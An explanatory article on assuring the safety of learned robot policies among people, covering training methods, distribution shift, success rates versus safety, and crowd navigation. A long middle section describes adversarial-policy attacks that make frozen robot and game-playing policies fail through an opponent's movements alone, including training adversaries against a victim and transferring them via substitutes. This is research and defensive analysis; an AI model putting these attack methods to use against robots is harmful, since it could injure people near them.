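# Safety assurance for learned robot policies among people and other agents

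## What is a learned robot policy, and what would assure its safety?

A learned robot policy is a program, usually a large neural network, that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor movements. Engineers train it on data rather than writing its rules by hand. Such policies now control warehouse machines, prototype household robots and some humanoid robots. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider could check, that a robot is acceptably unlikely to hurt anyone where its owner intends to use it. Engineers have done this for factory robots for decades, with methods that work. Those methods are harder to apply to a learned policy operating among people, because whatever the people do becomes part of the input from which the policy computes its next movement.

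### A cup of tea in a care home

A care home might use a wheeled robot with one arm to carry a cup of tea across the day room to a resident in an armchair and put it in her hand while staff and visitors walk past. This is only a little beyond current technology. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine humanoids bringing residents their coffee in the care homes of 2036. The Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, describes demonstration videos in which NEO, a home humanoid from the American company 1X, walks up to a person, takes a mug and carries it to the kitchen.

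Many times a second the robot's computer assembles an observation: the camera images, the angles of the arm's joints, the force on the gripper, perhaps a short history of all these. From the observation the policy computes an action, such as a target angle for each joint and a speed for each wheel. If o_t is the observation at step t and a_t the action, then

a_t = π(o_t),

where π is the policy, the learned function that maps observations to actions. The robot moves, the room changes a little, a new observation arrives, and the computation runs again. One complete run of the task, from picking up the cup to letting go of it (or dropping it), is a rollout. It can take place on a real robot or in simulation. At ten actions a second, a handover that lasts half a minute takes 300 passes through the loop.

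The observation does not separate the task from the background. A nurse who walks between the robot and the armchair changes the camera image, so she may change what the arm does without touching anything. She will also react to the robot, by slowing down or stepping aside, and her reaction will affect the next observation.

A policy is trained on a limited range of situations, such as certain rooms, certain chairs, and people who walk past at certain speeds and distances. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones in which the policy is used. For example, the day room may have lower chairs than the training rooms, or a visitor may reach over to take the cup for the resident, which nobody did in training. Unless its designers have added some way to detect unfamiliar input, the network computes an action from an unfamiliar observation just as it would from a familiar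 one, and the motors carry it out.

### How a policy comes by its behaviour

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, in which a person steers the robot through the handover many times while the computer records each observation and the action the person chose. Training then adjusts the network until its action for each recorded observation is close to the person's. 1X plans to gather such data in its customers' houses. According to SMARTmania, when 1X's robot NEO cannot do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a company employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot, and the session also serves to train the model.

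Imitation teaches a policy little about recovering from mistakes, because demonstrators are good at the task. They rarely let the cup drift towards somebody's shoulder, so the data contain few examples of how to bring it back. If the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking a bad action at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of at least one bad action over 300 steps is 1 − 0.999^300, or about 26%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a bad action tends to put the arm where no demonstrator had it, which makes the next action more likely to be bad too.

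Reinforcement learning does not require a demonstrator. The designer writes a reward, such as a point for a cup safely in the hand and a large deduction for a spill or a collision. The policy tries out actions over many rollouts, and training shifts it towards those that raise the expected total reward. The rollouts mostly take place in simulation, because trial and error around residents would be unsafe; 1X (2026) describes running reinforcement learning in Nvidia's simulation software. The designer must then decide how the simulated passers-by behave. A common approach where several robots or game players share a space is self-play, in which a policy trains against copies of itself. This provides an unlimited supply of partners and opponents at about the right level of skill, but the copies behave like the policy, and people in a day room may behave differently.

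A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. It differs from the policies above mainly in where training starts. Developers typically take a network already trained on large amounts of images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations, sometimes followed by reinforcement learning. VLAs are attractive because one policy can attempt many tasks, and an instruction such as "take the tea to the woman by the window" may work even if no demonstration included that window. VLAs are no longer confined to laboratories. The Chinese maker Galbot has developed its own for industrial work, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026).

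### What fences and fixed programs made possible

A welding arm in a car plant could kill a person, but the argument for its safety is simple. The arm repeats a fixed program, so an engineer can work out all the space it could reach, fence off that space, and wire the gate so that opening it stops the machine. The arm then cannot hit anyone outside the fence. This argument is appealing in large part because it holds even if the program is full of mistakes. The world's factories now run about five million industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body.

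Collaborative robots came later and made some of the fences unnecessary. JST's *Global shipments of robots that support industry will reach 680,000 units* (2024) defines a collaborative robot as one designed to interact directly with people "in a defined collaborative workspace". The arm may touch somebody, so the safety argument rests on limiting its speed and force so that contact does little harm. The word "defined" also matters, because it means somebody has studied the workspace, the task and the tool in the gripper beforehand.

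The tea robot cannot have a fence, since its task ends at a person's hand. It has no fixed program either. Even a trained network that always computes the same action from the same observation is unpredictable in a room full of people, because exactly the same observation never comes twice, and no engineer can list the observations that might come, let alone check the action for each. Many trained networks are deterministic in this way, so the usual distinction, made in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried, between "deterministic" traditional industrial robots and "probabilistic" humanoids that run on AI is slightly off.

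Limits on speed and force carry over better to learned policies, because they can cap the output of any controller. They still leave many hazards uncovered. A slow, gentle arm can pour hot tea into someone's lap, for example. Cutting the power, the oldest remedy, brings its own danger when the robot stands on two legs, because "it can fall over and crush you", as the safety engineer Michele Silva told the Journal. Digit 5, a humanoid that the American company Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

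Robot makers propose replacing the fence with what they call cooperative safety. A humanoid maker interviewed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* gives the example of a robot approaching a person in a warehouse aisle. The robot must first recognise that it faces a human and not a stone pillar, then power down whatever parts could cause harm. This is a sensible aim, but it makes the safety argument depend on recognition, which a fence does not need. Any weakness in the robot's perception then becomes a possible weakness of the safety function. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how errors spread through a robot's software, as when a misclassified object leads to flawed reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous movement. Most of the threats it catalogues begin with an attacker who tampers with sensors, training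 data or instructions, so they do not cover cases like the visitor who reaches for the cup.

### Performance, robustness, safety and assurance

Discussions of robots often run these four together, and a good deal of confidence rests on the confusion.

Performance is how well the robot does its task. It is commonly measured by the success rate, the share of rollouts that reach the task's goal, however they reach it. In September 2026 the California company Figure published results for its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes new to them. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that, counting only completed tasks, the success rate was 56%, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour.

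Robustness is how well a policy's behaviour holds up when conditions change. Figure's test is also relevant here, since unfamiliar homes are a distribution shift, and the rise from 9% to 56% is progress on that one kind of shift. A policy that copes with new furniture can still go wrong when a child runs past, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes it covers.

Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm, which a success rate doesn't measure. A tea robot that never leaves its charging dock has a success rate of zero and hurts nobody. Its success rate would be 100% if it delivered every cup, even if it knocked into a frail resident once a month on the way. Figure's 56% success rate would count both a half-folded towel and a fall onto somebody's foot as failures. A success rate does show how far a policy is from dependable, and small error rates add up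 quickly. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A robot can be safe without anyone having good grounds to believe it. Suppose the tea robot completes 1,000 test handovers and injures no one. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below about 0.3% per handover. A rate just under that limit would still mean an injury about every seventeen days in a home that serves twenty cups a day. The tests are therefore rather weak evidence of safety for this use, and weaker still if the day room differs from the test room.

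The "stated use" in the definition also matters, because a machine that is acceptable in an empty laboratory may be unacceptable in a day room. Evidence from the laboratory does not by itself show that the machine is acceptable elsewhere. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility's engineers recall that safety was far from a priority when they were a small academic team experimenting away from the public, and that it became central once they began to sell robots.

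### Where such robots work in late 2026

Humanoids get most of the attention, and their numbers are rising fast from a very low base. Rachman and colleagues report about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and, citing the Japanese firm Yano Research, around 82,000 projected for 2026. That forecast now looks high. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, so reaching 82,000 would take about 60,000 more in the second half. Counterpoint expects a little over 50,000 for the year. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 for the half-year and expects about 60,000 for the year, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Even 82,000 would be small compared with the more than 600,000 industrial robots that factories installed in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

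Humanoids that are shipped are often not put to work. Interact Analysis, in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026), put production in 2025 above 20,000 and found that only about a tenth of those robots went into real-world applications, mostly as small trials. The federation's own first count of humanoids, which excludes consumer and military models, was about 7,000 sold in 2025. Its secretary general told Reuters that many of those went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data (*Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, The Straits Times). For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research assigns over 60% of shipments to entertainment, data collection and research, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above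 70%. The two firms probably classify the same robots differently. For example, Counterpoint would count a humanoid rented out to dance at a shop opening as entertainment, while Smart Analytics Global may well count it as commercial.

None of these counts measures how many of the robots run on learned policies. Interact Analysis expects near-term deployments to remain mostly semi-autonomous, with hand-written rules or a remote human operator for some tasks. Many learned policies also run on arms and wheeled carts, which humanoid counts exclude. The shipment figures are therefore only a rough guide to how soon the safety question will become pressing.

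Factories and warehouses often still use physical barriers to separate robots from people. Agility has robots at nine customer sites and has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation, but its earlier Digit models had to work behind barriers, as Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports. Digit 5 is the first model the company has designed to work without them. According to techAU, early customers should get it in the first half of 2027, and it should go on general sale by the end of that year. Entertainment robots reach the public sooner and with less separation. Mint reports that one kicked a small child during a performance in China.

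Robots with learned policies are reaching homes last. In April 2026, 1X announced full-scale production of its home robot NEO at a factory that can build 10,000 a year, with the first customer deliveries planned for the same year. NEO weighs only 30 kilograms and has a soft body, which limits the harm it can do by contact. SMARTmania reports that the first units will manage basic chores on their own, and 1X has blocked cooking for now.

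## How can another agent's movements alone make a policy fail?

A nurse who walks past the tea robot changes the policy's input, usually to no effect. But someone could walk and position their body solely to make the robot fail, without touching it or standing in its way. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested how badly such an opponent can make simulated humanoids perform. Most later work on the problem builds on their experiments.

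### An attacker who can only move

An attacker can make a neural network misclassify an image by adding noise too faint for a person to notice. This was already well known by 2017, when several groups showed that such noise also misleads policies trained by reinforcement learning. But the attacker has to get between the camera and the network and alter what the camera recorded. Other people on a road have no such access. A pedestrian can step out, wave or lie down, which changes a car's camera image, but only in ways that physics allows. Gleave and colleagues point out that other road users cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

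In their threat model (what an attacker may know and do), the attacker therefore controls only one body in the shared world. The attacker can run the victim, the fixed policy under attack, as often as they like and watch its actions, but cannot inspect its weights. An adversarial policy is one trained under these rules to make the victim fail. It works by producing natural adversarial observations, which arise from physically possible behaviour but still make the victim act badly.

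The victim does not learn during the attack. This assumption is realistic for safety-critical systems, whose developers normally freeze a policy after testing it because further training could introduce untested faults.

### Why a frozen victim is an easy target

Gleave and colleagues model the encounter as a two-player Markov game:

M = (S, (A_α, A_ν), T, (R_α, R_ν)).

α stands for the adversary and ν for the victim. S is the set of possible states of the world, such as the positions and velocities of two bodies. A_α and A_ν are the sets of actions open to each player. The transition function T takes a state and both players' actions and gives the probability of each next state. R_α and R_ν are the rewards, and each player tries to maximise its own expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. The games in the experiments are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses.

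Such games are hard to learn when both players are learning, because the best move for one depends on a policy that keeps changing. Freezing the victim removes this difficulty. If π_ν(a_ν | s) is the probability that the victim takes action a_ν in state s, then the adversary faces the transition function

T_α(s′ | s, a_α) = Σ π_ν(a_ν | s) · T(s′ | s, a_α, a_ν),

where the sum runs over the victim's possible actions. The left-hand side no longer mentions the victim's action. From the adversary's position, the victim has become part of the physics, like gravity or friction. What remains is a single-player problem, a Markov decision process, which ordinary reinforcement learning can solve. The adversary does not know T_α, since a policy it cannot inspect sits inside it, but learning by trial and error does not require that knowledge. (If the victim has a memory, the contents of that memory have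 to count as part of the state.)

The reduction also holds for more than two players. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if everyone outside one party follows a fixed policy, the way the world changes depends only on that party's actions. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which describes a program for playing liar's poker, concludes from the same reduction that a compact network is enough for an opponent that has to beat only one fixed policy, while the program itself has to handle any opponent.

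The assumption of unlimited access to the victim is hard to meet when the victim is a physical robot. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, which would take 23 days without a pause against a robot that takes ten actions a second. A real attacker would therefore need a copy of the policy to run in simulation, or an attack developed on another policy that also works on this one.

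### An opponent that never stands up

The victims in the experiments were strong humanoid policies that Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had trained and published. They had been trained by self-play in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. Each policy observed the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for between 1.5% and 3% as many timesteps, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward was positive if the adversary won the episode and negative if it lost or drew. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

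In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker, trained by self-play, wins 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker wins 86%. It drops to the ground and stays there in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched, even though it could go past.

The 86% is precise for this pairing because it comes from 1,000 episodes. But it is little evidence of how common the weakness is, because the game had only one published runner and the adversary was the best of five that Gleave and colleagues trained against it. Kick and Defend, a penalty shootout with three victim kickers, gives somewhat broader evidence. The adversarial goalkeeper also stays on the ground, and it beats most of the kickers more often than normal goalkeepers do.

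Results were weaker in Sumo Humans, where a player loses by falling over, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, writes that the victim policies are strong on average but extremely poor in the worst case. He adds that the worst case would be hard to find by hand because the adversaries don't look like challenging opponents.

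### Did the victims fail because of what they observed?

To make these policies fail in most of the games, an opponent had to be unusual in the particular way that training had found. Gleave and colleagues also ran the victims against an opponent that moved at random and a limp one that applied no force to its joints. The runner in You Shall Not Pass had presumably met few opponents like these in training, yet both opponents won less than 1% of the time in that game and in the sumo games. Kick and Defend was an exception, with win rates of 30% to 50%, perhaps partly because a kicker can miss an unguarded goal.

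The adversary might also have won by physically getting in the way. To control for this, Gleave and colleagues created a "masked" victim by replacing the adversary's position in the victim's observation with a constant typical of the start of an episode. They changed nothing else. The opponents' win rates in You Shall Not Pass were as follows:

| Opponent | Normal victim | Masked victim |
|---|---|---|
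| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | about 1% |

Masking the runner's view of its opponent makes it do much worse against a normal blocker, as expected, but protects it almost completely against the adversary. The adversary runs the same policy in both cases and could obstruct a masked runner just as well, so its success must come from what the normal runner observes. This is the paper's most convincing result. The runner does much worse against the adversary when it can see its opponent, which is odd from the standpoint of decision theory, because an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse just by receiving extra information.

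The table also shows that these policies can't simply be ranked by strength. The adversary beats the normal victim, the masked victim beats the adversary, and the normal blocker beats the masked victim, as in rock-paper-scissors. Self-play works best when a policy that beats its predecessors is better in general, which is not the case here.

Game theory has a measure for this kind of weakness. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, define the exploitability of a policy π in a zero-sum game as

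expl(π) = V* − inf J(π, π′),

where V* is the payoff that π's side can guarantee with best play, J(π, π′) is the expected payoff of π against an opponent π′, and the infimum picks out the most damaging opponent. A policy that belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating, has an exploitability of zero. A trained adversary only gives a lower bound, because a more damaging one may exist. Even so, the runner's losses are enough to show that it and its self-play partner had not reached an equilibrium.

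Self-play improves a policy in small steps, which is likely why 680 million timesteps or more of it did not find this simple trick. An upright blocker would probably have to pass through many worse policies before it learned to lie down in just the right way, and training would push it back each time. The adversary started from scratch, so it had no good upright strategy to give up.

Methods other than self-play also have this problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar test in a two-player game, using policies from several training methods. A new PPO opponent was trained against each frozen policy. Against policies whose two players had each learned independently, the opponent eventually won 96% of the time on one side of the game and 91% on the other. Against policies from league training, which uses a varied pool of opponents, it won 94% of the time on both sides.

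Gleave and colleagues also asked whether a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of its input. The adversary's joints supply 24 numbers to the victim's observation in Sumo Humans and 15 in Sumo Ants, where both players have four-legged bodies. The attack did much worse in Sumo Ants, which is consistent with the hypothesis and with earlier findings about image classifiers. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the Ants' stability may explain the result.

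Finally, they recorded 128 activations inside the victims' networks at each of 20,000 timesteps and fitted a statistical model to those that occurred against a normal opponent. Under this model, the activations were least likely when the victims faced the adversary. They were only slightly more likely against the random opponent, though, which hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Unusual activations therefore accompany the failures but do not explain them on their own.

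### A robot that freezes because of someone across the road

The humanoid games are contests, and a humanoid has to keep its balance. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a robot would be safe with no opponent and about the simplest job one could design.

The simulated robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. It earns 1 point for picking up each box and 2 for putting it on the cart, and loses 0.005 points per timestep, so the maximum score before the time penalty is 6. An episode lasts at most 500 timesteps. A simulated human moves about on the far side of a road that neither can cross. The human cannot touch the robot, block it or take its boxes.

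The robot observes twelve exact numbers rather than camera images: the coordinates of the robot, the human, both boxes and the cart, and the number of boxes each agent is holding. Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO, each alongside a human who took random actions, and all five came close to the maximum score. They then froze the robots and trained three adversarial humans against each one. Each adversary gained whatever reward the robot lost.

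The adversaries learned to loiter near a corner of the map. In a typical failure, the robot delivers one box, sets off for the other, then stops and stays still for the rest of the episode. In the worst pairing, the robot's mean return fell by 126%, from a little under 6 to roughly −1.5. A robot would get that score if it picked up one box, never put it down, and stood still until time ran out.

Some of the adversaries also worked on robots they hadn't trained against, though the effect varied a good deal from robot to robot. One robot's mean return fell by 6.05 points when it met an adversary trained against a different robot. The same adversary harmed another robot more than that robot's own adversaries did. The need for unlimited access to the victim is therefore less reassuring, because an attacker might train a substitute policy, develop the attack on that, and then try it on the real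 target. But the five robots shared one algorithm, one network design and one training human, and differed only in their random seeds. Transfer between two companies' products would be a much harder test, which Lim and Soh did not attempt.

### Why does it work?

In both sets of experiments, the policy failed because it turned correct observations into bad actions. The humanoids received their opponent's joint positions directly from the simulator, and the box-carrying robot had a complete and exact description of its world. Better cameras and recognition would therefore not have prevented these failures. Robots with cameras have this problem in addition to perception errors. Lim and Soh's result also suggests that an attack can work through a small input, since the human's position takes up only two numbers.

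Novelty is a better candidate, but it can't fully explain the failures, because the runner coped with random and limp opponents that were also new to it. The evidence is thinner for the box-carrying robot. An agent that picks each step at random tends to stay near its starting point, so the robots had probably seen few humans standing in corners. Lim and Soh did not test how often a motionless human in an unfamiliar spot would freeze the robot, so we don't know whether the adversary found a rare bad spot or whether most corners would have had the same effect.

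Lim and Soh consider another possibility, which is that the network never learned to ignore an input it had no use for. The human's position has no bearing on moving boxes, so a sensible policy would disregard it. The easiest way to do this is to set the weights on those inputs to zero. To see why training may not do so, suppose the first layer of the network computes

z = W_r x_r + W_h x_h + b,

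where x_h is the human's position, x_r is the rest of the observation, W_r and W_h are weights, and b is a constant. If the human stays near one place throughout training, W_h x_h hardly varies, and b can absorb it. Many different values of W_h then lead to the same actions and the same reward, so training exerts almost no pressure on W_h. Later the human walks to a corner, x_h changes by some amount δ, and the first layer shifts by W_h δ. Training has done little to settle how the rest of the network responds to this shift.

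Lim and Soh measured the weights and found that those on the human's position had indeed not gone to zero. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the weights also stayed above zero in robots that had trained with a wider-ranging human, and the adversaries could no longer freeze those robots.

A separate study found evidence that networks are bad at ignoring irrelevant inputs. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) added irrelevant numbers to the observations of simulated robots without changing their tasks. With 50 such numbers, a robot arm with 6 real inputs scored 12, against 925 for an arm that received only the real ones. A walking robot with 24 real inputs was unharmed by 50 irrelevant ones, but its score roughly halved with 100. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough network could learn to ignore the extra inputs, but that training on a limited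 budget may give them too much weight. Their distractors were random processes rather than an adversary, and the damage appeared as poor scores during training. Lim and Soh's robots had few irrelevant inputs and scored very well until they encountered a human whose movements made them fail, so a good score doesn't prove that a policy has learned what to ignore.

In the humanoid games, masking the opponent's position made the runner do worse against normal blockers, so the position was useful and the runner was right to rely on it. Useless inputs therefore cannot explain why the runner failed in those games.

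The explanation that best fits both sets of results is that training determines a network's output well only in situations like those it has covered. In other situations, the output is more or less arbitrary. Most of these arbitrary outputs are harmless, which is why a random opponent usually loses, but an adversary is a search procedure that finds the harmful ones. This is still a hypothesis. Lim and Soh say that the precise mechanism is unknown, and they ask whether the fault lies with neural networks in general or with PPO in particular, since all their robots were trained with PPO, as were the humanoids.

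### What later work has added

Peng and colleagues made policies trained with other algorithms fail too, which is some evidence that PPO is not the cause. Their adversaries are "neutral" agents that take no part in the victim's task, like the human across the road. In a highway driving simulation with three victim cars, three neutral cars and two others, the victims' success rate fell from 100% to 12%. At a simulated intersection it fell from 72% to 28%. On four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, win rates fell from 95% or more to 10% or less. However, a neutral car can block the victim, and the adversaries were rewarded partly for delaying the victim's task. Peng and colleagues ran no masked control, so we cannot tell how much of these drops came from confusion and how much from obstruction.

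*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tries to strengthen the attack by having a language model write the adversary's reward. The model proposes several candidate rewards, adversaries are trained on them, and the model revises the best reward over four rounds. The adversary also gets a bonus for changing the victim's observation as little as possible while changing the victim's next action as much as possible, which is close to a formal definition of a natural adversarial observation. This adversary wins 65% of episodes in Sumo Humans, compared with 37% for the method of Gleave and colleagues. In a task where a car merges onto a highway, the figures are 60% and 33%.

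Jiang and colleagues report 85% for their method in You Shall Not Pass and 51% for the older method, but Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% for the older method. The victims or the amount of training may have differed. Either way, part of the apparent progress seems to come from a weak baseline.

In a side experiment in the same paper, Jiang and colleagues forced the victim to take random actions at a limited number of moments. Choosing those moments at random raised the victim's failure rate in Kick and Defend from 48% to 51%, while choosing moments that a trained selector had marked as critical raised it to 83%. An adversary can therefore make its victim fail by causing a few bad actions at the right moments.

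Great skill at a task does not protect a policy from such attacks. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games. The adversaries do not play Go well, but they win by luring KataGo into serious blunders, and human experts can learn to do the same without a computer's help. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences and found that none withstood newly trained adversaries. A Go program has no body or sensors, so these results are not direct evidence about robots.

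The attack has also worked on small physical robots. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, used ten wheeled e-puck2 robots whose task was to gather in one place. They trained an adversary in simulation, froze it, and let it control one of the ten. It lured another robot away from the group, which none of the earlier attack methods did in the same arena. The victim's mistake is less surprising than the runner's, since it had learned to gather with the other robots and the adversary was one of them.

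Wu and colleagues used larger robots, two four-legged Unitree Go2s about the size of a dog, in a touchdown game where a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, they measured each training method's exploitability by its worst result against a pool of opponents. For eight existing approaches to safe reinforcement learning, the strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 54 to 75 percentage points, compared with 11 points for their own method. None of the opponents had trained specifically to beat a particular policy, so a dedicated adversary might well do better against all nine methods.

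A real robot then played against a person on the field, with ten trials per method in each role. When the robot attacked, policies from four of the existing methods avoided safety violations in 60%, 30%, 20% and 0% of trials, compared with 80% for the new method. The person was playing to win, not searching for inputs that would confuse the robot, and could physically get in its way. The trials therefore show how these policies perform against a determined person, but not how many violations were caused only by what the robot observed.

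## Does this happen with real robots and people who mean no harm?

Most of the opponents described so far learned their behaviour in training, and the person who faced the four-legged robot was playing to win. Few people in a care home's day room will resemble either. Some will behave unlike the people the policy encountered in training, as a visitor late for a bus might. A few may test or obstruct the robot on purpose. An optimised attacker, who uses a computer to search for whatever makes the policy fail, is the least likely to appear. The evidence is uneven, and comes mostly from simulations for unfamiliar behaviour, mostly from news reports for obstruction, and from controlled experiments for optimised attacks.

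### People unlike those in training

Researchers often train robots to move through crowds by surrounding them with simulated pedestrians who follow a rule called optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA). Each pedestrian heads for a goal and adjusts its velocity to avoid the others, assuming they will do their share of the avoiding. Real people often break this rule, for example by stopping to read a message.

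*Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (Pohland, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested a policy trained in this way among up to 20 simulated pedestrians. Some followed ORCA with unfamiliar settings, some used a different avoidance method, and some walked in a straight line without avoiding anyone. None was trying to cause a collision. The robot hit somebody in 26% of 100 runs, with 153 collisions in all, or about six per run in which it hit anyone. However, a robot that followed ORCA itself, without learning, hit somebody in 31% of runs, so this weakness is not unique to learned policies.

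Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, tested a simpler change. In their simulation, 20 pedestrians and a robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second share a square 12 metres across. They let a fifth of the pedestrians rush at up to 2 metres per second, about the pace of a slow jog. Success rates fell as follows:

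| Learned method | Usual pedestrians | 20% rushing | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCrowdNav (2023) | 89.1% | 69.7% | 19.4 |
| CrowdNav++ (2023) | 86.1% | 73.2% | 12.9 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 74.2% | 18.5 |
| The same, with uncertainty as an extra input | 94.1% | 77.0% | 17.1 |
| Full method, simple predictor | 96.0% | 87.1% | 9.0 |
| Full method, learned predictor | 96.9% | 87.2% | 9.8 |

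Nearly all the failures were collisions, since these robots hardly ever ran out of time.

The full method predicts where each pedestrian will be and draws a circle around the predicted position. The radius δ is a running estimate of the prediction error:

δ_t = δ_{t−1} + γ(e_t − α),

where e_t is 1 if the latest prediction missed by more than δ_{t−1} and 0 otherwise, γ is a step size, and α is the share of misses the designer will accept. With α at 0.1, for example, each miss enlarges the circle by 0.9γ and each hit shrinks it by 0.1γ, so the radius settles where about a tenth of predictions miss. When somebody starts to run, the predictions miss more often and the circle grows. Training then limits how far the robot may intrude into the circles. This limit seems to matter more than the information, because a policy that merely received the uncertainty as an input lost almost as much as one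 without it. The protection costs time (about 18 seconds per trip instead of 13), and a robot that still hits somebody in 13% of crossings would be unacceptable in a day room.

When Yao and colleagues had people walk in tight groups, the plain policy's success rate dropped to 71%. But when they replaced ORCA with another standard pedestrian model, all the learned methods did better than in training conditions. A change in people's behaviour is therefore a reason to test again, but it does not by itself predict failure.

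In *PopNavShift* (September 2026), Tan, Zheng and colleagues asked whether the robot controller that looks best would change if the same pedestrians were in more of a hurry. They gave a language model 600 written descriptions of fictional people and asked how each would react to a robot in eight situations. A fixed formula turned the answers into a walking speed, a preferred clearance, a reaction delay and four other settings. The researchers then replayed 312 encounters with the same geometry and starting positions, changing only the mix of people. They compared three controllers: one that swerves late, one that pulls aside early and waits, and one that shares the avoidance with the pedestrian.

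In the cleanest comparison, Tan and colleagues used 202 of the fictional people twice, once with little time pressure and once with a deadline. For each pair of controllers, they checked whether the one that did better among relaxed pedestrians still did better among hurried ones. The order reversed in 8.6% of comparisons based on the robot's travel time, and in 22.4% of those based on the average delay to pedestrians (each person's walking time with the robot present minus the time without it). Deadlines reduced the delay around two of the controllers and increased it around the one that pulls aside early. A developer who measures only the robot's travel time would miss most of these effects.

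PopNavShift shows that a test result can depend on which people are walking past the robot. It does not show that learned policies fail, because all three of its controllers follow hand-written rules. Nobody calibrated the language model's answers against real pedestrians. The size of the effect also depends on the simulator. On one matched set of encounters, delay rankings reversed in 10.5% of comparisons under one model of pedestrian motion and in 35.2% under another.

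One experiment with real people gave a more reassuring result. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) tested a Honda robot that balances on a ball in a 3.6 by 4.5 metre laboratory space. A network trained on recordings of pedestrians predicted where people would go, and a conventional planner chose the robot's path ten times a second. Volunteers walked normally, walked straight ahead as if the robot were not there, or suddenly turned back. The network's average error rose from 26 centimetres when people walked normally to 28 when they ignored the robot and 35 when they turned back. Yet the network gave no statistically significant improvement in safety or speed over simply assuming that everyone would keep walking at their current velocity. Frequent replanning may have compensated for the errors. But the experiment included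 only ten trials per predictor in each of the unusual conditions, so it could have detected only large differences.

### The frozen robot

A robot among people can also fail by doing nothing. Roboticists call a robot "frozen" when its planner finds no path that looks safe and it stays where it is, even though a person in the same place would walk on.

In Yao and colleagues' method, the circle around a predicted position has a radius equal to the robot's radius, plus the person's, plus the estimated prediction error. With 0.2 metres for the robot, 0.4 for the person and 0.5 for the error, the radius is 1.1 metres, so each circle is 2.2 metres wide. The error figure is about how far off Poddar and colleagues' best predictor was at the end of its forecasts when people turned back. If a planner treats these circles as forbidden, one pedestrian would block the narrowest pavement in PopNavShift,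 which is 1.8 metres wide, and two side by side would block the widest, which is 4.2 metres.

People get through gaps in a crowd because others make room for them. A planner that predicts everyone's path as if the robot were absent leaves this out. It could instead predict how people will respond to the robot, but then the robot relies on them to respond, and a distracted visitor may not.

Pohland and colleagues ran into both sides of this problem when they varied the distance that their robot's training told it to keep from people. At 0 metres it often collided. Above 0.1 metres it often ran out of time because it was too cautious. They had more success with a distance that depends on the person,

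d = ρ + 0.2,

where ρ is the policy's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how far that pedestrian's behaviour departs from ORCA. Together with changes to the training and the network, this cut the number of collisions from 153 to 28, with timeouts in 2% of runs. Pohland and colleagues note that keeping a greater distance helps less in tight spaces, which is where freezing is most likely.

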